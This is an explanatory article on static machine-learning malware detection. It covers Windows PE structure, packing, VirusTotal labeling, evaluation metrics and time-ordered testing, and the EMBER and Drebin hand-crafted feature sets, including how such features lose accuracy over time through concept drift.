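# Hand-crafted and learned features in malware detection

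## How a detector judges a program without running it

Malware is software written to do harm, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom or stealing passwords. Malware detection is the task of telling such programs from benign ones, if possible before they run. For a long time, detection relied on people who studied each new threat and wrote down how to recognise it. Since the 1990s, researchers have also trained statistical models on large collections of known programs, and commercial antivirus products now use such models alongside the older methods.

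### From signatures to classifiers

A signature is a pattern, such as a particular run of bytes, that an analyst finds in a known malicious file. The antivirus product then looks for that pattern in every file it scans. A signature matches only what the analyst has already seen. Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that malware authors can scramble a program so that its bytes change while its behaviour stays the same, and a single variant may then circulate as many files with no fingerprint in common. Analysis is also slow, often taking an expert around 10 hours per malicious program. The same survey cites a finding that 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines were each found on only one machine, so a widely used scanner keeps encountering files that nobody has examined.

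Classifiers are meant to handle those unexamined files. Developers collect many programs labeled malicious or benign, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then classify files outside the collection, but its reliability depends heavily on what the collection contained. Many researchers took their benign examples from an ordinary Windows installation, and Raff and Nicholas describe resulting models that learned to find the string "Microsoft Windows" and treated everything from other makers as malware.

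### What a Windows program file contains

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. When a user starts one, the Windows loader reads the file, maps the pieces it needs into memory and starts running the code. The layout below follows Microsoft's specification (2017).

| Part, in file order | What it holds | What the loader needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A tiny MS-DOS program, kept for compatibility, which prints a message that the file cannot run in DOS | Two values: the opening letters "MZ" and the position of the PE header |
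| PE header and "optional" header | Processor type, number of sections, creation time, memory layout, and a directory of important locations | Most fields, though a creation time of zero is legal |
| Section table | Name, position, size and permissions of each section | Everything except the names |
| Sections | Code, data, the import table, and resources such as icons | The contents that the program uses |
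| Appended bytes (the overlay) | Anything after the last section | Nothing |

Despite its name, the "optional" header is compulsory in a program file. Section names, however, are only labels. Matt Pietrek, writing in Microsoft's MSDN Magazine in 2002, noted that a section called FOOBAR is just as valid as one called .text, the customary name for code. Each section must also start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, typically 512, which leaves unused gaps between sections. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) note in *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of Windows malware detectors, that the loader ignores the appended bytes. Quite a few parts of a file can therefore change without affecting what the program does.

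The import table is the part of the file that comes closest to describing what the program is meant to do. Programs get most of their abilities, such as opening files or connecting to a network, from shared libraries that come with Windows. The import table lists the libraries and the functions the program uses from each, and the loader fills in the functions' addresses at start-up. Anyone who reads the file can see the list, but it may be incomplete, because a program can also load a library and look up its functions while running.

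Static analysis means judging a program from such contents without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a controlled environment, usually a virtual machine, and records the functions it calls, the files it creates or deletes, and the network connections it opens. This gives direct evidence of behaviour, but it requires running every suspect file. A program may also behave differently from one run to the next, and some malware checks whether it is being monitored and, if so, hides its malicious behaviour. A static detector avoids these problems and can classify a program before it has done anything, but packing makes this much harder.

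### Packing

Packing a program means compressing or encrypting its contents and attaching a small routine that restores them in memory at run time. Ordinary developers do it to shrink files or protect their code, and malware authors do it to hide theirs. A static detector can analyze the restoring routine in a packed file, but the packed contents look close to random.

Packing also distorts training. In the collections that researchers use, a much larger share of the malicious files than of the benign ones is packed, so a classifier can learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malice, as *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) explains. In the experiments in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), researchers scanned files with detectors, packed the files with UPX, a common packing tool, and scanned them again. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, correctly classified 90.7% of the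 benign files as benign before packing and 68.1% after, while its detection of malware fell from 97.2% to 92.2%. A classifier based on short byte sequences also lost more accuracy on benign files than on malware. The paper attributes this pattern to the uneven mix of packed and unpacked files in the training data.

This makes good results on packed malware hard to interpret. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports that the share of packed samples ranges from none to 99% depending on the type of malware, and that the static models it tested still detected samples protected with off-the-shelf packers. The models may have picked up on signs of malicious code that survive packing, or they may have partly learned to associate packing itself with malware.

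### Families and labels

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code or origin. Conficker, a family prevalent in 2008 and 2009, went through five major revisions. Families vary greatly in size. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) counted 6,787 families in *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files. Twelve of them supplied 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 had five files or fewer. A detector can therefore get a high average score by recognising a few common families.

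Every file in a training set needs a label, but an expert needs 10 hours to label one by hand. Researchers who need millions of labels therefore use VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on any file a user submits. Joyce and colleagues called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded the rest. The wait matters because products update their verdicts as they learn of new threats. For example, 6,315 files that no product flagged at first later had enough detections to count as malware.

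The votes are noisy, too. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 products re-scan 14,423 new Windows files every day for more than a year. Products often changed their verdicts, and more than half of the changes were reversed the next day. Individual products did not become stable over time, but labeling a file malicious when at least a set number of products flagged it gave mostly stable labels, for any threshold from 2 to 39. Stable labels can still be wrong, and products falsely flagged benign files with scrambled code so often that no threshold worked well for those files.

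Any detector that learns from such labels has training data that lags behind the newest malware by weeks or months. Its training and test sets also lean towards easy cases because the disputed files are dropped, which inflates its measured accuracy.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most classifiers output a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the detector flags a file as malware. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files wrongly flagged. Researchers usually report how much malware a detector catches at a fixed FPR, often 1%.

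At a 1% false positive rate (FPR), most of a detector's alarms can be false if malware is rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 benign files and 10,000 malicious ones with the baseline detector of Joyce and colleagues, which catches 94.48% of malware at that rate. It raises 10,000 false alarms and 9,448 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms are wrong. On their test set, which is half malware, 99% of the same detector's alarms at the same threshold would be correct, because there are far fewer benign files for each malicious one. This is why many uses call for an FPR below 0.1%.

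Two other measures recur in the literature. ROC AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, and it needs no threshold. If three malicious files score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious file wins in eight of the nine possible pairings, for a ROC AUC of 0.89. The F1 score does depend on a threshold. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of malware caught, through their harmonic mean:

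$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A detector that catches 60 of 100 malicious files and wrongly flags 20 benign ones has a precision of 60/80 = 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. When benign files far outnumber malicious ones, ROC AUC can be high even though most alarms are false. On the 6,315 initially missed files, mixed with the benign test files, the EMBER2024 baseline had a ROC AUC of 0.95, but its precision averaged over all levels of recall was about 0.57.

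### Testing in time order

A detector is put to use after its training data is collected. Programs keep changing as compilers, libraries and operating systems change, and malware changes faster because its authors are trying to avoid detection. These changes, called concept drift, make the detector less accurate. Whether a test reveals this loss depends on how the researchers divide their files into training and test sets.

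Researchers traditionally split files into training and test sets at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, they shuffle the files, divide them into ten parts, and test a model on each part after training it on the other nine. A time-ordered split instead trains on files up to some date and tests only on later ones. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of a 2019 conference paper, compared the two methods on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. It used two detectors with the same expert-chosen features: Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network. Under ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, they scored 0.47 and 0.36.

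A random split between training and test data makes a detector look better than it is. It almost guarantees that the training set contains relatives of the malware in the test set, and one known variant may be enough to detect many others. In real use, a new family has no relatives in the training data. A random split also lets the detector train on samples newer than some of those it is tested on.

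Strict time order is one of three conditions that Kan and colleagues set for a fair test. The second is that benign and malicious test files must come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector may separate old files from new ones, for example by spotting functions that did not exist when the malware was written. The third is that the share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware scored an F1 of 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were.

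To sum up decay in one figure they proposed the Area Under Time, the average height of the F1 curve over N successive test periods:

$$\mathrm{AUT}(F_1, N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k)+F_1(k+1)}{2}$$

Here F1(k) is the score in period k, and 1 is perfect. Over 48 months Drebin scored 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. Measured in three-month windows, though, Drebin's score fell from 0.75 at the start to 0.14 at the end, with partial recoveries in between. Scores also depend on the choice of dates. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this "temporal luck" and averages over several splits. On one dataset Drebin then averaged 0.72 and DeepDrebin 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10, so a small lead on one split means little.

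Windows detectors seem to lose accuracy more slowly. When Kan and colleagues trained a model on three months of Windows files from 2017, it kept an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. However, each of their malware samples had at least 40 detections on VirusTotal, which probably favours files that are easy to detect. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of a detector built on similar features fell from 0.948 to 0.905 across four successive test periods between June 2023 and December 2024.

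### Who decides what the classifier sees

Packing, late labels, false alarms and drift cause problems for every static classifier, but designs differ in the input they give the classifier. In what Ponte and colleagues call feature-based models, an expert decides which properties of a program to measure, writes code to extract them, and has to keep that selection up to date. End-to-end models take the raw bytes of the file, and a neural network learns its own features from them during training.

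## How experts turn a program into a feature vector

A feature-based detector needs every program converted to a feature vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Many Windows malware researchers build these vectors with a public format called EMBER. Anderson and Roth (2018) released the first version along with data on 1.1 million files. Joyce and colleagues released version 3 in 2025, partly because the older code depended on outdated software. Version 3 describes each PE file with 2,568 numbers. Version 2, which uses 2,381 numbers, is still in use, for example in *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification* (2026).

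The EMBER code first reads the file and records raw features that a person can understand, such as the creation time or the names of the imported functions. It then converts these into numbers. Anderson and Roth published the raw features, so other researchers can try a different conversion without the files. This is useful because copyright law often forbids sharing benign programs.

### What the structure of the file reveals

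The table lists the groups of features that come from the structured parts of the file, apart from the import table.

| Group | What it records | What an expert expects it to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General file data | File size, entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look), first four bytes | The file type, and whether most of the file consists of compressed or encrypted data |
| DOS header | Every field of the old MS-DOS header | Values that ordinary build tools do not write |
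| PE and "optional" headers | Processor type, creation time, linker version, sizes and positions of memory regions | Which tools built the program, and settings that make little sense together |
| Data directories | Name, size and address of each special table, such as resources or debugging data | Unusual contents, such as resources large enough to hold another program |
| Sections | Name, size on disk and in memory, entropy and permissions of each section, plus the size and entropy of the appended bytes | Packing |
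| Exported functions | Names of the functions that the file offers to other programs | Whether the file is a library, and names that a known family reuses |
| Rich header | An undocumented record, left by Microsoft's linker, of the tools behind the file | The author's build environment, which related files may share |
| Authenticode signature | Number of certificates, whether the signer vouches only for itself, signing date, gap between signing and compilation | Whether an identifiable publisher stands behind the file |
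| Parser warnings | 88 kinds of error or warning that come up while software reads the file | Changes that somebody made after compilation |

The packer UPX creates a section called UPX1 for the packed data and one called UPX0, which is empty on disk and reserves memory for the unpacked program. These names identify UPX, but malware authors can change them. It is harder to avoid reserving the memory, so the ratio between a section's size on disk and its size in memory is a useful feature. Version 3 of the feature set adds this ratio and uses fewer entries for section names than older versions did.

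Parser warnings are useful for a similar reason. Packers and manual edits often leave a file that Windows will run but that does not quite follow the specification, such as one with a table that points to an address outside the file. Joyce and colleagues added the warnings as features because many malicious files do not parse correctly.

If the software cannot parse a file at all, or the file is not a Windows program, only the general data, string features and byte statistics remain. They fill the first 696 entries, and the rest are zero. Joyce and colleagues trained separate classifiers on this reduced set and got ROC AUCs of 0.993 for Linux programs, 0.991 for PDF documents and 0.987 for Android apps. Plain statistics on bytes and strings thus carry a lot of information, at least when the test files are no more than 12 weeks newer than the training data.

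### Entropy and the byte histograms

The byte histogram is the simplest group. It holds the share of the file's bytes that have each of the 256 possible values. Large compressed or encrypted areas make the shares more equal than they are in ordinary code or text, and entropy sums up this evenness in one number. If $p_i$ is the share of a block's bytes that have value $i$, the entropy in bits per byte is

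$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Values that do not occur add nothing to the sum.

Take a block of 1,024 bytes that repeats the letters "AB". Each letter makes up half of the block, so

$$H = -\left(\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac12\right) = 1$$

If a block contains each of the 256 byte values four times, in no visible order, every share is 1/256. The base-2 logarithm of 1/256 is −8, so the entropy is 8, the maximum. Encrypted and well-compressed data comes close to this. The formula ignores order, so a block that counts from 0 to 255 four times also has an entropy of 8, even though it is perfectly predictable.

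Joyce and colleagues illustrate their format with a fictitious file of 8.8 million bytes. Its code section has an entropy of 6.29. The file's 6.9 million appended bytes have an entropy of 7.998, so an analyst would suspect that they contain compressed or encrypted data. But a legitimate installer can look much the same, because the files it carries are compressed too.

Whole-file figures also hide small areas. A few kilobytes of encrypted code in a large program barely change its byte histogram. Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, therefore measured entropy locally. They moved a 1,024-byte window through the file in steps of 256 bytes, computed each window's entropy, and paired it with every byte in the window. They then counted the pairs in a grid of 16 entropy ranges by 16 byte-value ranges, which gives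 the 256 numbers of the byte-entropy histogram.

The "AB" block would put all 1,024 of its counts into one cell of the grid, because A and B have neighbouring byte values (65 and 66) that fall in the same range. The random-looking block would put 64 counts into each of the 16 cells in the top entropy row. The grid therefore counts a byte value found among machine instructions separately from the same value found in compressed data, which Saxe and Berlin found useful in practice. EMBER uses the same idea with windows of 2,048 bytes and steps of 1,024, and divides the counts by their total.

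The grid still leaves out most of what the file contains. It does not record where a window was or the order of its bytes, so an analyst could not recover a single instruction from it. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), which introduced MalConv, makes this criticism of Saxe and Berlin's features and cites it as a difference from reading the raw bytes.

### Strings

EMBER treats any run of at least five printable characters as a string. It records how many there are, their average length and how often each character occurs in them. The early versions also counted four patterns: "C:\" for file paths, the opening of a web address, "HKEY_" for entries in the Windows settings database, and the letters "MZ". Since every PE file begins with "MZ", extra copies may mean the file contains another program that it will unpack and install. This is weak evidence, because "MZ" also appears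 by chance about 15 times in every million random bytes.

Version 3 of EMBER counts 76 strings or patterns. Those in the example file include "btc_wallet", "certificate", "connect" and "crypt". A Bitcoin wallet address may be part of a ransom demand, and "crypt" may come from code that locks a victim's files, but a backup program that encrypts its archives would also match "crypt". EMBER stores the counts but not the text, partly to protect private information in benign files.

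### Imported names and the hashing trick

File size can go into the vector as a number, but the names of imported functions must first be converted. Windows and its libraries offer thousands of functions, and new ones keep appearing, while the vector's length must stay fixed. EMBER solves this with the hashing trick. A hash function converts each name to a number, always the same one for the same name. The code divides this number by the number of bins and adds one to the bin whose position equals the remainder.

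Suppose there are eight bins, numbered 0 to 7, and the hash of a name is simply its number of characters. (Real hash functions mix all the characters, so that even similar names usually end up in unrelated bins.) A program imports four functions:

| Function | Use | Characters | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreateFileW | Opens or creates a file | 11 | 3 |
| WriteFile | Writes to a file | 9 | 1 |
| InternetOpenW | Prepares for internet access | 13 | 5 |
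| SetWindowsHookExW | Intercepts events such as keystrokes | 17 | 1 |

The result is the vector (0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), in which WriteFile and SetWindowsHookExW have collided in bin 1. A program that imports the harmless CopyFileW instead of SetWindowsHookExW would get the same vector, because CopyFileW has nine characters and also falls in bin 1. No classifier could tell the possible keylogger from the file copier using these eight numbers alone.

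Suppose a later program imports GetTempPath2W, a function that none of the training files used. Its name has 13 characters, so it lands in bin 5. The code doesn't need updating, and the vector keeps its length. But the classifier will treat the new function as if it were InternetOpenW, because bin 5 stood for that function during training. If the bin had been empty in every training file, the classifier would have learned nothing about it and would ignore the new function.

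In EMBER, Anderson and Roth hashed the names of imported libraries into 256 bins and combined library and function names, such as "kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA", into 1,024. If a program imports 100 functions, about five pairs of them will share a bin by chance. Saxe and Berlin hashed all imports into 256 counters, hashed some of their other features as well, and reported only a minor loss of accuracy. EMBER also hashes exported functions, section names and, in version 3, the entries of the Rich header.

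### How much each group contributes

In version 2, imports take up 1,280 of the 2,381 numbers. Sections get 255 and strings 104, according to *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025). The number of entries says little about how useful a group is. Saxe and Berlin trained a neural network on each of their four groups separately, using 431,926 files, and measured how much malware it caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

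| Features | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Header fields | 86.7% |
| Strings | 68.8% |
| Byte-entropy histogram | 61.1% |
| Imports | 22.8% |
| All four | 95.2% |

The import features might have done better with more bins. The other figures are probably too high, because the researchers split the files at random. When they trained on files compiled before the end of July 2014 and tested on later ones, all four feature groups together caught 67.7% of the malware.

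The groups also overlap. Packing a program raises its entropy, flattens its byte histogram and hides its strings. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) found that these three groups vary together in the 2018 EMBER data. In the 2024 data, they looked for pairs of groups that give more information about malice together than separately. The strongest pairs came from the headers, data directories, signatures and imports, and combining a pair added as much as about 0.20 bits. (One bit would be enough to settle whether a file is malicious when both answers are equally likely.) A linker version may be unremarkable alone but look odd next to a particular signature, so a good classifier has to weigh features in combination.

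### From the vector to a score

The usual classifier for EMBER vectors is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT). A decision tree is a sequence of tests, each comparing one entry of the vector with a fixed threshold. The outcome of one test determines which test comes next, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A GBDT runs the file through every tree, adds up the numbers from the leaves, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

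$$F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_T(x), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, $T$ is the number of trees, and $f_t(x)$ is the value at the leaf that the file reaches in tree $t$.

A detector with three trees might score an unsigned file with an entropy of 7.6 as follows. The first tree checks whether the entropy exceeds 7.2 and then whether the file has a signature, and adds 0.8. The second tests two import bins and adds 0.6. The third finds no parser warnings and subtracts 0.2. The total is 1.2, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.77. This is below the threshold of 0.871 that Anderson and Roth set for their baseline, so the file would pass as benign. That threshold kept the false positive rate below 0.1% and caught about 93% of the malware in their test set.

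Training builds the trees one after another. Suppose the file above is malicious, so its correct score is 1. The algorithm starts from a score of 0.5, and the first tree raises it to 0.69, an error of 0.31. The algorithm fits the second tree to the errors that remain across the whole training set, which reduces this file's error to 0.20. The third tree raises the error to 0.23, which can happen because each tree is fitted to many files at once. To choose each test, the algorithm compares many features and thresholds and keeps the combination that reduces the total error most. Entries that never reduce the error are not used in any tree.

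Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 leaves each. Joyce and colleagues used 500 trees with 64 leaves each, and required at least 100 training files at every leaf to keep the model from memorising individual files.

Trees suit this kind of input because each test looks at a single entry, so entries can have very different scales, such as a file size in the millions and a share below 1. Saxe and Berlin, by contrast, found that their neural network trained substantially better once they took the logarithm of every feature. A tree can also make one test depend on another, as in the example, where the missing signature counts only because the entropy is high.

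Experts can add features to the vector whenever they think of something new to measure. GrammaTech (2026), a software security company, presented a detector that adds patterns from the disassembled code and results from a tool called capa. Capa uses expert-written rules to identify a program's abilities, such as logging keystrokes. These features also go to boosted trees.

### Drebin: a yes or no for every name

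*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), the best-known feature set for Android, instead gives every name its own entry. An Android app comes with a manifest, a file that declares what the app needs and which parts it has, and software can easily disassemble the app's code. From the manifest, Drebin takes the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system messages that start it, such as the notice that the phone has finished booting. From the code, it takes calls that need a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls to functions on a list of suspicious ones, and all network addresses.

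The choice of features reflects what analysts knew about Android malware at the time. Much of it sent text messages to expensive numbers, which requires the SEND_SMS permission. An app that calls a protected function without requesting the permission may be designed to bypass Android's restrictions.

The vocabulary, meaning every name seen in any of the apps, had about 545,000 entries. An app's vector has a 1 for each name it contains and a 0 everywhere else, and since nearly all entries are 0, the software stores only the names that are present. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight $w_s$ for each name $s$. The score is the sum of the weights of the names in the app:

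$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

In Drebin's scores for FakeInstaller, a malware family that hides in copies of popular apps and sends costly text messages, the features that contributed most on average were the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84) and the telephone hardware (0.57). Features typical of benign apps have negative weights, which lower the score. With apps split at random into training and test sets, Drebin detected 94% of 5,560 malicious apps at a false positive rate of 1%.

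The classifier had trouble with families that were missing from the training data. Adding ten examples of a family raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent, which suggests the classifier relies heavily on names that members of a family share. For example, one of the strongest signs of the GoldDream family was the address of a single server.

This design has no entry for a name outside the vocabulary, so an app that contacts a new server gets the same vector as an otherwise identical app that contacts no server. The hashing trick would have put the new address in some bin. The yes-or-no entries also leave out how often the app calls a function, in what order and with what data. Because the score is a plain sum, each name adds the same amount whatever else the app contains. Arp and colleagues point out that access to location and to the network is suspicious mainly in combination,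 since together they let an app report where its user is.

Drebin also misses code that it cannot read directly from the app. An app can encrypt part of its code, download it later, or call a function by a name that it assembles while running. Drebin records calls that decrypt or load code, so it can detect that something is hidden, but not what. It also does not recognise a component once the app's author has renamed it.

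Researchers still use the format, but in a much smaller form. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and built the vocabulary from the 2013 training apps alone, to keep the test in time order. They then dropped every entry that hardly varied across apps, which for a yes/no entry means roughly any name found in fewer than one app in 1,000. This left 2,390 of the 501,525 entries. They used hashing for file paths, domain names and other open-ended text recorded while running the apps.

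### The case for hand-crafted features

One advantage is that the input is smaller. Stored at four bytes each, the 2,568 numbers of an EMBER vector take up about 10 kilobytes, while the fictitious file of Joyce and colleagues takes up 8.8 megabytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses EMBER features on the grounds that processing raw bytes takes too much computation. Drebin's trained model was only about 280 kilobytes, and in 2014 it could classify an app on an ordinary smartphone in 10 seconds on average.

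Training is also fast. Anderson and Roth converted the raw features into vectors in 20 hours on a laptop, then trained their baseline in 3 hours. Training MalConv on the same files took ten days on two graphics processors, and it scored slightly lower. These times exclude the work of designing the features, which experts don't have to repeat for each new model unless the features need changing.

The last argument is that an expert can name what the detector measures. Drebin inserts the names of the features with the largest weights into sentence templates, so a user reads that the app sends text messages or communicates with a certain server. This works for only some of the features in EMBER. An analyst can interpret "high entropy in the appended bytes", but an import bin may stand for dozens of functions, so the analyst has to check the raw features to see which of them the file contains.

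## Why hand-crafted features go out of date

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, the 2017 paper that introduced MalConv, argues that hand-crafted features stop working because malware authors adapt, so experts have to keep changing the code that extracts them. Writing that code also takes expert effort, because malware often exploits bugs and ignores the rules of the file format. The paper proposes replacing the code with a neural network that reads the file's bytes, which would also make the work easier for other researchers to reproduce and extend.

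This argument concerns code and the people who maintain it. A detector without such code can still lose accuracy over time. The same paper lists concept drift among the difficulties of its own approach, since new build tools, new libraries and new malware change the raw bytes too.

Hand-crafted features go out of date in four ways. The code that extracts them can stop working or start to give different results. Programs can contain names that the vocabulary lacks. The platform can change, so that programs look different from the ones the expert had in mind. Finally, a feature that the code still extracts correctly can stop indicating what it used to. These problems need different remedies, only some of which require an expert.

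### The code ages: EMBER

Extraction code can go out of date even when nobody wants to change the features. Anderson and Roth's code for versions 1 and 2 of EMBER, which came with datasets of files from 2017 and 2018, relied on LIEF, an open-source library that parses program files. They pinned it to LIEF 0.9.0 (Romain Thomas, *Release 0.9.0*, 2018), which requires Python 3.6, as Joyce and colleagues note.

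A classifier needs the same file to produce the same numbers during and after training, so the library version is pinned. If a later release corrects how the library reads the import table of a slightly malformed file, the file's vector changes although the file has not. The trees then compare the new numbers with thresholds learned from the old ones, and the score changes without any error message.

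LIEF has changed a great deal since 2018. The release notes for LIEF (2024) list 35,292 added and 39,392 deleted lines since the previous version, in a restructuring that mostly affected the code for PE files. *LIEF v0.17.0* (Thomas, 2025) announced another reworking of the PE code. Version 1.0.0 followed in July 2026, and its announcement (LIEF, 2026) describes years of correcting mistaken early design decisions. Such corrections help most users, but someone with a classifier trained on the old output has to stay on the old release or check how the new one changes the features.

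For version 3, Joyce and colleagues replaced LIEF with pefile, a library written entirely in Python that depends on no other software. According to a post on their new dataset, a single version of pefile is more likely to install on future releases of Python, and later versions of pefile are unlikely to change the calculated features. The switch was maintenance and did not make the features any better at separating malware from benign files.

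They also revised the features themselves, cutting entries for section names and adding groups such as the Rich header and parser warnings. This did need expert judgement about what had become worth measuring.

A classifier trained on version 2 vectors also cannot take version 3 vectors as input. Researchers cannot convert the old datasets to version 3 without finding the original programs again, because the datasets contain only recorded features, and those from 2018 do not include the Rich header. Elastic, the security company that owns the original EMBER code, archived it in April 2026.

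EMBER's features had one major public revision between the 2018 dataset and 2025, which is not much maintenance. A company whose detector faces live attacks probably revises its features more often, but EMBER's history doesn't show how much more often.

### New names

Android shows how fast a vocabulary falls behind. Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, extracted Drebin features from 75,000 apps dating from 2017 to 2019, and then from 6,250 apps from the first three months of 2020. For each type of feature they computed the share of names in the newer apps that had not occurred in any older one:

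$$\text{share new} = \frac{|F_{\text{new}} \setminus F_{\text{old}}|}{|F_{\text{new}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of names in the older and newer apps, and the numerator counts the names found only in the newer ones.

| Type of name | Names in the 2020 apps | Share new |
|---|---|---|
| Activities (an app's screens) | 13,370 | 60% |
| Services | 2,249 | 54% |
| Receivers (components that react to system messages) | 1,351 | 52% |
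| Providers (components that share data) | 903 | 47% |
| Messages that an app's components respond to | 1,704 | 46% |
| Network addresses | 10,113 | 34% |
| Requested permissions | 703 | 33% |
| Protected or suspicious calls, permissions those calls use, hardware | 423 | 0% |

Nearly half of all the names were new. App developers choose the names in the upper rows and can call a screen whatever they like. Android defines the names in the last row. That row shows zero partly because Drebin looks for suspicious calls on a list that experts drew up, so a function missing from the list never becomes a new name, however many apps call it.

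Minnei and colleagues trained Drebin without the four types of component name, which are unstable. Precision stayed about the same, but recall and F1 were lower than with all features in every quarter from April 2020 to June 2022. Malware authors often make a new version by lightly changing an old one, and the component names they leave in place help a detector recognise it. So a name can be short-lived and still useful, although attackers can easily change it.

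### New platforms

A new version of Android comes out about once a year, adding functions and deprecating or removing old ones. Updated apps then look different from the apps in the training data, whether or not they are malicious. Kamol and colleagues measured this change in features of the call graph, a record of which functions in an app call which others. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For a yes-or-no feature, it equals the difference between the two groups' shares of apps that have the feature. The average statistic across the call-graph features, relative to 2013, rose from 0.0006 to 0.1405 by 2025.

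These features changed more in benign apps than in malicious ones, which Kamol and colleagues attribute to new Android functions, frameworks and development practices. Features can therefore go out of date without any effort by malware authors. Drebin-style features from the manifest and code changed less.

Windows changes as well. Microsoft introduced ARM64EC, a type of program file that mixes code for two kinds of processor. In September 2025, according to Thomas, the latest versions of Ghidra and Binary Ninja, two tools that analysts use to take programs apart, could not process these files accurately. Errors in such tools carry over into features that depend on disassembled code.

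### When a feature stops meaning what it meant

A feature can also fail even when the extraction code works and the vocabulary contains the right name. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) separates three changes that can make a classifier's training data out of date: changes in the frequency of features, $P(x)$, in the share of malware, $P(y)$, and in the probability that a program with given features is malicious, $P(y \mid x)$. The paper reserves "concept drift" for the last of these, but many authors use it for all three. *ADAPT* (2025) links changes in $P(x)$ to updated functions and new abilities in benign apps, and changes in $P(y \mid x)$ mainly to the evolution of malware.

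Take a single feature, such as the permission to send text messages. If $\pi$ is the share of apps that are malicious, $a$ the share of malicious apps that request the permission, and $b$ the share of benign apps that do, then the probability that an app requesting it is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{permission}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi) b}$$

The following numbers are invented, but show how little has to change:

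| Situation | $\pi$ | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training time | 10% | 40% | 2% | 69% |
| Malware stops sending text messages | 10% | 5% | 2% | 22% |
| Benign apps start to request the permission | 10% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Malware becomes rarer | 1% | 40% | 2% | 17% |

In all three later situations, the classifier keeps using the weight it learned when the figure was 69%. *Transcending Transcend* also describes an extreme case, in which a new malware family looks exactly like benign apps in every feature the detector measures. No choice of weights would catch it, so an expert would have to think of something new to measure.

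*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind of ageing. It tests each feature for a statistically significant link to malware or to benign programs, and checks whether the link points the same way in the training data and in later data. A feature set is more stable when more of its features pass. The measure uses only feature values and labels, so it applies to any detector with data in that format, but someone has to label the later programs first.

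One reason why links between features and malice break is that malware families come and go. Kamol and colleagues counted the malicious apps in each family by year:

| Family | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 11,824 | 2,259 | 32 | 17 |
| Kuguo | 3,304 | 4,025 | 3 | 8 |
| Dnotua | 5 | 35 | 3,547 | 5,053 |

The malware families Dowgin and Kuguo had almost disappeared by 2017, so a detector that learned to recognise them in 2014 had few samples left to find. Families that last can also change. *TIF* (2025) gives the example of Airpush, whose feature distributions shifted because Android's functions changed and the family became more or less common over time.

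Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, studied the stability of families on 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025. They found 1,380 families, of which only ten occurred in every year up to 2024. For those ten, they compared the features found in successive years with the Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

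Six of the ten families, including Airpush, had fairly constant scores, while the scores of Umpay, Fakeapp and Dnotua fluctuated sharply, especially around 2017 and 2018. A constant score means that a family changed at a steady pace, whether fast or slow. But few families lasted, which suggests that most of the change comes from one family replacing another.

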